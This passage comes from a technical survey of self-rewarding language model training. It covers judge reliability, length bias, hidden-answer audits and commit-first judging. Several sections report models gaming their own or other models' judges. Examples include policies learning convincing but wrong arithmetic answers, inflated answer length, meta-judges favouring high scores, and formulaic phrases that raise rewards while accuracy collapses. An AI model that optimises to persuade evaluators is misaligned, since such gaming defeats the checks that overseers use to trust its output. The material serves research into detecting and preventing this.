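Suppose $\theta_1 = 0$, $\theta_2 = 1$ and $w = 0.5$. If the single-answer loss is nine times as sharp, joint training settles at 0.1, close to the position that matters for judging single answers. Averaging the two models with equal weights gives 0.5 however sharp the losses are. Counterfactual pairs should produce a loss that is sharp in the directions that determine whether an answer meets the criterion and flat in directions such as style and length. In the experiments, joint training beat model averaging on all six criteria, with a mean of 90.4 compared with 86.6.

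The gain of 2.5 points over single answers is less certain than its small error margins would imply, because they come from running each trained judge ten times, and the researchers trained each judge only once. Adding the pairs also roughly doubled the number of training examples and updates. The correctness questions come from TruthfulQA, and the same question can appear in training with its correct answer and in the test with an incorrect one. The counterfactual for such a training example is a new incorrect answer, which may closely resemble the one in the test.

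The pairs are not always minimal either. In the paper's example, someone asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives instructions, and the counterfactual is a refusal that shares almost no wording with it, so a judge could tell them apart by the refusal phrase alone. A closer pair would keep the advice on protecting your belongings in both answers and add one usable instruction to the worse one. The experiments do not include pairs made from altered requests, so they cannot show how much of the gain depends on the two answers being close.

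## Self-Rewarding Language Models: a model that scores its own answers

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding training in 2024. The model grades its own answers and then trains on the grades, so developers can construct preference pairs without knowing how to make an answer worse. An ordinary reward model stays fixed while the policy improves, but here one model is both policy and judge. Yuan and colleagues hoped that each round of training would improve the model in both roles, so that a better judge would supply better labels for the next round.

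### How a round works

The starting model, $M_1$, is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on human-written answers and grading examples. In each round, the current model writes four answers to each new prompt and grades each answer three times, out of five. The answer with the highest average grade becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. If the averages are equal, no pair is formed. Training on these pairs with DPO produces the model for the next round.

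The first round used 3,964 pairs to produce $M_2$, and the second used 6,942 pairs to produce $M_3$. The rejected answers seem to be essential, because adding only highly graded answers as examples to imitate did not help.

The table shows the main results. The baseline is the same Llama model trained only on the human-written answers. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

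| Measure | Baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length, in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K arithmetic | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
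| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

### Longer answers

The win rate doubled over the two rounds, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long. GPT-4 tends to choose longer answers, so we can't tell from the win rate alone how much the answers improved. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the increase.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* also reports a small human evaluation with 50 prompts. For each pair of answers, three of the paper's authors compared the two without knowing which model had written which. Later models beat the baseline more often, which agrees with GPT-4's judgments. However, the annotators could still see how long each answer was, which may have influenced them, and 50 prompts leave a wide margin of error.

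Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also note that their prompts contained few reasoning tasks. A third possible explanation is that the model cannot reliably tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones when it grades them.

Later experiments used a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues ran three rounds of self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while average length grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%, so nearly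 all of the gain in the ordinary win rate came from longer answers.

Other models did improve after the correction. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, and its length-controlled rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9%. The 70-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 20.0% to 35.6%. Both models had first learned to grade from examples with explanations by GPT-4o, so they may have started as better judges than Zhou and colleagues' model.

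### How much the judge improved

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on held-out human rankings from Open Assistant, the collection that also supplied the seed data. Adding the 1,630 grading examples raised agreement with those rankings by 13.6 points, while the two self-rewarding rounds together added only 3.0. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from examples filtered using human rankings.

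The remaining gain may still be real, and it is interesting because the self-generated pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues think the model became a better judge by getting better at following instructions in general. But three points is a small change on a test set of 541 examples, and chance could explain part of it.

The grading prompt had a larger effect than either. The baseline model agreed with the human rankings 65.1% of the time when the prompt awarded points one at a time for relevance, coverage and other qualities, but only 26.6% of the time when the prompt had it choose among five descriptions of quality. The researchers chose the better prompt after comparing several, so human judgment influenced the labels here too.

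### Why the contrast fades

DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, and self-rewarding training shrinks that difference. As the model improves, its worst answer to a prompt improves along with its best. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the training pairs from their Llama 3.1 8B runs. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over the rounds, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

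They connect this to the DPO gradient, which contains the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected answers, they derive the bound

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \rVert \;\le\; C\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert,$$

where $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the right-hand side approaches zero, provided that $C$ does not grow. The other factor in the gradient, which measures how wrong the model is about the pair, doesn't compensate. Every round starts with the current model as the reference, so this factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, however similar the two answers are.

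The proof assumes that an answer's probability changes smoothly with its representation and that each text corresponds to exactly one representation. Text is discrete, so the result is better read as an explanation than a guarantee. A reward model's last layer has a similar problem, since its updates also shrink as the two answers' features get closer.

A narrow gap also makes the labels less accurate, which may do more harm than a weak gradient. Suppose the judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one answer is truly 1.8 points better, the judge ranks the two correctly about 99% of the time. If the difference is 0.2 points, the judge is right only about 61% of the time. Training then pushes the model away from many answers that are at least as good as the chosen ones.

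### Rejected answers from an earlier model

Wang and colleagues keep the chosen and rejected answers distinct by drawing on models from two stages of training. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The chosen answer is the current model's highest-scoring one, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the 14, which will often come from the initial model.

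DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen answer, the new answer replaces the chosen one. The researchers then go back to the current model and train it on the revised pairs. Each round requires two DPO runs, so they compare two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

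With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.44% (27.9% with length control), compared with 19.69% (19.9%) for ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. A version without the future model reached 29.06% (25.7%), although it ran for four rounds. The method helped less with the 70B Llama, where the win rate rose from 32.9% to 33.7% and the length-controlled rate from 35.6% to 38.7%.

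Using old answers as negatives assumes that what changed during training was an improvement. The current model still scores both answers, but if it has learned to write longer answers and also to overrate them, the initial model's short answers will usually lose. The pairs would then reinforce length more strongly than before. The trained model's answers were somewhat longer than those from ordinary self-rewarding, at 2,063 characters compared with 1,882. Controlling for length removes part of this concern, and an advantage of eight points remained.

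A stronger judge did not clearly solve the problem either. When a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, AutoJ, scored the answers in ordinary self-rewarding instead of the model itself, the final win rate rose from 19.7% to 28.9%, which Wang and colleagues count as a significant improvement. But the length-controlled win rate was 19.6%, about the same as with the model's own scores. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, AutoJ's labels raised the final score from 8.8 to 13.8.

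### Two reward signals in one model

Developers can use a DPO-trained model to rank answers in two ways. They can have it grade the answers in writing, or they can compute its implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised each answer's probability relative to a reference model. If self-rewarding works as intended, the two rankings should usually agree. Zhou and colleagues compared them over three rounds with Mistral-7B and found that they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs.

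Two random rankings would also disagree half the time, so in this experiment neither ranking predicted the other. Even for pairs from the previous round, where DPO had just trained the implicit reward to fit the written grades, the new model's grades matched it no better than chance. The model's written grades were apparently close to random. On RewardBench, they identified the better answer about 50% of the time for Mistral-7B and 60% for the Instruct version.

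Zhou and colleagues train the two signals to agree. Let $P$ be the probability that the first answer is better according to the implicit reward, and $Q$ the probability according to the written judge. Their consistency loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathbb{1}[P \text{ confident}]\left(\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + H(Q)\right)\\ &+ \mathbb{1}[Q \text{ confident}]\left(\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + H(P)\right).\end{aligned}$$

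A signal counts as confident if it gives one of the answers a probability above 0.7. Each confident signal is a fixed target for the other. The entropy $H$ is largest at a probability of 0.5, so including it in the loss stops the two signals from agreeing only because both are undecided. DPO uses only the pairs on which the two signals agree, and the labels of these pairs are updated throughout training.

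After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Training with written grades alone left it at about 10.7%, while the implicit reward alone raised it to 14.2% and labels from an external reward model raised it to 15.9%. On RewardBench, labels on which both signals agreed were more accurate than labels from either signal alone.

Like other consistency losses, this one can be just as low when the two signals agree on a wrong answer as when they agree on a right one. Any tendency toward right answers therefore has to come from the starting model, which had learned from example answers and 2,000 examples of judging.

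It is also unclear how much the consistency loss contributed. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round without it, the model still improved from 18.5% after the second round to 22.7%. But that model had already been trained with the loss for two rounds, so the experiment cannot show what would happen without the loss from the beginning.

### Using disagreement to soften the labels

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares successive versions of the model instead of two signals within one version. The current model and its predecessor both rank five answers to each prompt by implicit reward. If the rankings differ a lot, training should rely less on the labels.

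The comparison uses Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. Five answers form ten pairs. If the models agree on eight of them, $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Averaging $\tau$ over all prompts gives a consistency rate $C = (\tau+1)/2$, which is 0.8 in this example, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c).$$

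The second term reverses the label. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the model gives the chosen answer a probability $C$ of being better. At $C = 0.8$, the loss is therefore smallest when the gap between the two implicit rewards is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, so the gap doesn't grow without limit. At $C = 0.5$, the two terms have equal weight and the best gap is zero.

The method made the most difference where ordinary self-rewarding failed. The table shows average accuracy on five question-answering and arithmetic benchmarks. In this comparison, the ordinary method also ranks answers by implicit reward, and the external judge is a trained reward model that had access to correct answers.

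| Starting model | Before self-rewarding | Ordinary, two rounds | CREAM, two rounds | External judge, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 2 | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

For Llama 2, CREAM's softer labels prevented a nine-point drop in accuracy but raised it only one point above its starting level, while the external judge raised it ten points. CREAM can therefore limit the damage from bad labels, but it cannot supply the information that a weak judge lacks.

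Wang and colleagues motivate the method with pairs of equally good answers, which no model should rank confidently. But their algorithm averages consistency over all prompts and applies the same $C$ to every pair, so an obvious comparison and a near-tie receive equally soft labels. The average also does not measure accuracy, because a model that repeats its predecessor's ranking mistakes will still be consistent with it. In the Llama 3 experiment, consistency under CREAM rose from 0.73 to 0.92 between rounds, while the models' accuracy at ranking answers remained at or below 70%.

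### Judging the judgments

Self-rewarding directly trains the model to write answers but only indirectly trains it to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training pairs for judging. The model writes 11 judgments of each answer, and for each prompt the researchers select the answer whose scores vary most. The same model then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares that answer's judgments two at a time, in both orders. These comparisons rank the judgments, and the highest- and lowest-ranked become the chosen and rejected judgments for DPO.

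The method also controls length by choosing the shortest answer among those with scores near the top and rejecting the longest among those near the bottom. If the scores for one prompt run from 2.5 to 4.5, then under the final round's setting, answers above 3.7 count as near the top and answers below 3.3 as near the bottom. The preference for shorter answers doesn't come from the model's scores, because the researchers decided in advance that shorter is better when quality is similar.

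Four rounds of training with a meta-judge raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

There is less evidence that the judge improved. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labeled, the final model agreed with the labels 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for self-rewarding and 56.0% for the untrained model. On pairs that each model had chosen from its own rankings, the two methods both scored about 64.5%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

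The meta-judge also developed strong biases. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, it increasingly chose whichever judgment came first. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The contrast between the scores of good and bad answers faded again, this time because nearly all of them were close to the maximum. The researchers trained the judge for only two of the four rounds and named position bias as an obstacle to continuing. Because the same model was both judge and meta-judge, adding a second level of judging did not remove the need for a reliable judge.

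### Extending a set of preference labels

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero and the reward cannot rank them. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) therefore starts with models already trained with DPO on an existing preference dataset. Its method, DICE, uses their implicit rewards to label new answers and repeats DPO for two rounds. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by more than eight points for both models tested. DICE needs no new human labels, but the original dataset determines which answers the implicit reward favors.

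Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, similarly extend a set of labels to train a separate reward model. They train the model on 15% of a preference dataset and use it to label the rest. At first, they keep only pairs in which the model gives one answer a probability above 0.55 of being good and the other a probability below 0.45. When too few such pairs remain, they switch to pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3. These pairs can contain two good answers or two bad ones. They retrain the model on the selected pairs and repeat the process until too few pairs qualify. The table shows the resulting accuracy for Llama 3 8B.

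| Dataset | 15% of the labels | With self-labeled pairs added | All the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summarize | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

On the first three datasets, self-labeling recovered most or all of the difference between training on 15% and 100% of the labels. On Stack Overflow there was no difference to recover. Even 15% of a dataset the size of HH-RLHF is about 25,000 comparisons, many times more than the 1,630 grading examples in Yuan and colleagues' seed data. The UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4, although the paper counts them as human.

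Huang and colleagues also give a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. It assumes that the first reward model and its confident labels are both right more than half the time. These assumptions seem too weak, because a reward model's errors are usually systematic and do not cancel out. If it confidently scores longer answers higher, retraining on its confident labels will strengthen that bias. In the experiments, the second round helped least, and accuracy fell for Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback.

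### What the 2026 theory proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, ask why repeated self-rewarding can succeed even with a poor starting model. They replace written grades with a simpler reward, the log-probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives to the whole answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$, so each round shifts probability toward answers that were already more likely. For example, if a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\beta = 0.5$, the exact update cubes the probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 17% and 5%. A second round gives the first answer 99%. The update doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so even if the second one is, its probability falls from 30%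 to about 1%.

The theory concerns how reliably a model can make this update from a limited number of sampled pairs. The main quantity is the "policy condition number",

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of one quarter for every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 4. For long texts, the number can be enormous. A model that gives its preferred word a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives the whole text a probability of about 0.00003, and $\kappa_t$ is about 38,000.

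Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most one half. They prove that for some problems, any algorithm that trains for one round on $n$ samples has a failure rate of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that the training can choose from. When $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, more data of the same order will not make one round reliable. Intuitively, a model that spreads its probability over many answers rarely samples its favorite, so the data say little about it. This is a worst-case result and does not mean that one round fails on every problem.

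A probability below one half matters because models often write by picking the most likely next word. Suppose one answer starting with "Yes" has a probability of 40%, and three answers starting with "No" have 20% each. The model picks "No" first, because the three answers total 60%, and ends up with a 20% answer even though the "Yes" answer is twice as likely.

For $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, Fu and colleagues prove that the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favorite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is, up to constants and logarithms, no more than

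$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),$$

where $q = 1/\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}$. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its favorite answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favorite and the runner-up. The theorem also assumes that the set of available models contains the ideal result of an update. Only the second term in parentheses depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

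The bound does not fully support that conclusion. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so that model gives its most likely answer a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt, and $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the permanent term, and any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound for a single round, ignoring the omitted constants and logarithms. A starting model with a very large $\kappa_0$ also has a very small $c$, which makes the permanent term large. Repeated rounds may still help in practice, but the theorem does not show that they make up for a bad starting model.

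More importantly, both results concern the model's confidence in its most probable answer, not the quality of that answer. Fu and colleagues assume the two are connected, using log-probability as a proxy for the model's assessment of an answer's quality. They cite *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) in support, which reports that confidence is a useful reward for reasoning tasks. But that paper averages the probabilities of only the words in the final answer to a mathematics problem, ignoring the rest of the solution, so its results do not show that the probability of a whole essay measures the essay's quality.

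The assumption also fits poorly with the method the theory is meant to explain. Every additional word lowers a text's log-probability, so using log-probability as the reward generally favors short answers. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to write answers more than twice as long, which suggests that its written grades rewarded something else.

A model's confidence can also grow while its answers get worse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter and was rewarded for agreeing with its other samples. Without a strong enough bonus for exploring other answers, training collapsed, and the model mostly settled on the same letter for all the questions. This counts as success by Fu and colleagues' definition, because the model puts almost all its probability on one answer to each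 question. A repeated letter is easy to notice, but when answers are open-ended, a developer may need to check the model against correct answers that stay hidden during training.

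## Training against a model's own verdicts, checked with hidden answers

Most tests of self-rewarding models measured progress with another language model, such as GPT-4. A rising win rate could therefore mean that the answers had improved, or only that they had become more convincing to language models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, distinguished these possibilities by running a similar loop on questions with known answers and keeping those answers out of training.

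### The hidden-answer audit

The questions come from GSM8K. For each training question, a Qwen3 model writes four answers and grades each between 0 and 1 without seeing the correct answer. A grade of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance. If the model accepts some of its answers and rejects others, DPO trains it on a pair of one accepted and one rejected answer. The main experiment runs for two rounds of 128 questions each.

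Zhou then checked the model's final answers to GSM8K's 1,319 test questions against the answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or influenced training. The model had to reply in a fixed format with a final answer and a trace of its reasoning, and its thinking mode was off. Zhou suppressed reasoning to keep accuracy low on a task the model could otherwise do well.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Five rounds of training gave much the same result on a smaller test set.

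### Why the gap cannot exceed one minus accuracy

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge's pass rate $p$ combines the correct answers it accepts with the wrong ones it accepts:

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am.$$

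Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036. The pass rate was therefore $0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$, and the gap was already 0.51. In one of the three runs, training raised $f$ to 0.906 and barely changed $a$ and $m$, which is enough to push the pass rate above 0.9. The final gap, averaged over the runs, was 0.735, so about two thirds of it existed before training.

Since $f$ cannot exceed 1 and $m$ cannot be negative, the gap cannot exceed $1-a$. This bound is true by arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment does test whether training pushes the gap towards the bound while accuracy stays the same. For the 4B model, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.79.

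Before training, only about 28% of the answers the judge accepted were correct, and nearly all of those it rejected were wrong. Most DPO pairs therefore probably contrasted a convincing wrong answer with a less convincing one, and training on them made the convincing wrong answers more likely.

### Where the gap stays small

The policy's accuracy strongly affects the size of the gap, as Zhou's results for four settings show.

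| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The headline result therefore describes a small model that was not allowed to reason. Allowing it to reason removes most of the gap but does not make the judge reliable. The judge in the third row still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept.

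Accuracy can also be low without any handicap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason freely and write programs for LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. Unit tests served as the hidden check. About 30% of the programs were correct, and the model accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones before any training. Choosing among 16 programs per problem by the judge's verdict widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Best-of-n sampling can therefore exploit a judge without changing the policy.

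The result also varies between models and runs. Zhou repeated the GSM8K loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate fell by 5.5 and 1.2 points, and the false-positive rate did not rise. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, apparently because it was a stricter judge and accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

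### Testing the cause

Because the same model was both policy and judge, the pass rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the original, untrained judge grade the trained policy's answers. On a subset of 128 questions, its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model and from 44% to 93% for the 8B model, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were tidy but contained arithmetic errors, and they became shorter on average, whereas answers in the self-rewarding experiments became longer.

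Another control used the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts, with the same algorithm and questions. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Training on the true labels changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than one point and raised accuracy by three points. DPO itself therefore did not cause the inflation. The small accuracy gain also shows that this policy could improve only a little without room to reason, even with perfect labels.

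### Judges from other model families

If the policy had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a judge from another developer should have rejected the wrong answers. Zhou had several other models grade the same answers, without further training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
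| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Requiring agreement among all three families helped little. The 55% in the last row comes from the most favourable of the three runs, which averaged 65%. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, they would all have misjudged about 47% of the wrong answers in this run ($0.906 \times 0.568 \times 0.918$). The actual rate was higher because they tended to misjudge the same answers.

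Zhou explains this with a simple model in which each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is. A panel of such judges is then also more likely to accept more plausible answers, under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. A policy that learns to write more plausible wrong answers will therefore raise the acceptance rate under all such rules. The argument holds only if the judges all rely on the same plausibility and nothing else. A judge that redid the arithmetic would not fit the model, and adding one to the panel could help a great deal.

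Training against the whole panel made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 56% of wrong answers before it and 85% after.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou's ordinary judging prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. A stricter version required the model to work out the solution before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. After training, the judge with the stricter prompt still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-question subset. The share fell to 1.2%, or about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers, when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's and accept the candidate's only if the two matched. A judge that never saw the candidate's answer while solving did equally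 well on the full test set, accepting 1.0% to 1.2% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

A bound explains why this works. If a candidate is wrong and matches the judge's answer, the judge's answer must be wrong too. A judge that works independently of the candidate therefore satisfies

$$f \le 1 - b,$$

where $b$ is the judge's own accuracy on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7%. The measured rate is lower because two wrong answers rarely coincide. Zhou also uses the bound as a test. A judge that can solve 93% of the problems but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers cannot be comparing them with a solution of its own, whatever its instructions say. Zhou concludes that the candidate's answer was steering the judge, an effect known as anchoring.

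Some of the improvement may come from more room to reason, as well as from less anchoring. Qwen3-4B answered 21% of the test questions correctly as a policy and 93% as an independent solver, so the solver evidently had much more room to reason. In the Gemma experiment, the solver could use 2,048 tokens with its thinking mode on, while the ordinary judge had 256. Testing a judge that has the same room to reason, but doesn't have to commit to its own answer, would show how much of the improvement comes from each.

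Committing to an answer first also works as a training signal. When Zhou used the independent solver's verdicts to label the DPO pairs, the solver accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This stopped the policy from learning to mislead the judge, but the policy's arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

The bound offers little protection if $b$ is low. When an 8-billion-parameter judge committed first on the programming problems, the gap after choosing among 16 programs fell from 0.38 to 0.23. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

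Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 12 batches of eight programs for a task, and each new batch started from the two best-scoring programs. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the code with a standard template from the evaluation package DeepEval. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

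One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The judge gave high scores to programs that failed the hidden tests, 90 of 96 in one run and 93 of 96 in another. A typical program also merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, the number of failing programs with high scores fell to zero in both runs.

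On the other task, parsing written durations, the repair made the problem worse. The count rose from 37 and 41 programs to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution accepted malformed input and the search converged on similar mistakes.

Developers can check for this problem for pennies, as Gozel did by having each judge solve each task three times and running the solutions through the hidden tests. Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task. It solved the interval task only once, so the repair probably worked there partly because the judge happened to commit to a correct solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and it passed only 4 faulty programs out of 96 even without committing to a solution first. A more capable model is therefore not always the better judge for a particular task.

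The study covers only four small tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges, and discloses this. Gozel's survey of eight popular evaluation packages suggests that few developers use the repair. None of the 24 relevant default configurations makes the judge commit to an answer before seeing the candidate, and nine have it work through the problem with the candidate already in view.

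Committing first also requires answers that a program can easily compare, such as integers. Two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a grading rubric or a set of tests before reading the response, but leaves this to future work.

### Rewarding the probability of "Yes"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about GSM8K answers, but at first accuracy rose steeply. They show the model a problem and a solution and ask, "Is the answer correct?" The reward for a solution $y$ to problem $x$ is

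$$r(x,y) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{question}).$$

The policy writes six solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In the main experiment, the current policy also acts as the judge.

The accuracy of Rentschler and Roberts's policy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with an answer key. Zhou's policy started from similar accuracy and did not improve. The most obvious difference is that Rentschler and Roberts let their policy write out its reasoning, which made solving the problem an easy way to earn a higher reward. Zhou's policy mostly lacked that option. Low accuracy leaves room for reward hacking but does not by itself make it the easiest thing to learn.

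When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the rewards of four judges from different developers made training smoother, but accuracy still eventually collapsed. This agrees with Zhou's result for panels of judges. Stopping early would avoid the collapse, but deciding when to stop requires some correct answers, as with ICM.

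A small amount of ground truth helped much more than extra judges. For a fraction of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the judge's prompt before asking the question. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

Surprisingly, 1% is nearly enough. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may also explain it. Suppose the policy has learned to persuade the judge, so two solutions to an ordinary problem get "Yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. Their rewards differ by only 0.01. When the judge is given the correct answer, a right and a wrong solution might get 0.99 and 0.01, a difference in reward of 4.6, which is more than 400 times as large. The method subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide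 by the spread, so these few problems could dominate the updates when persuasion has made the other problems uninformative. If so, the 1% figure may not carry over to methods that rescale the rewards within each group.

### Majority votes and self-certainty

Some methods avoid asking for a verdict altogether. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. The others get 0. No judge reads the reasoning, so persuasive wording has no effect. Self-certainty instead rewards a model for making confident predictions at each word. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

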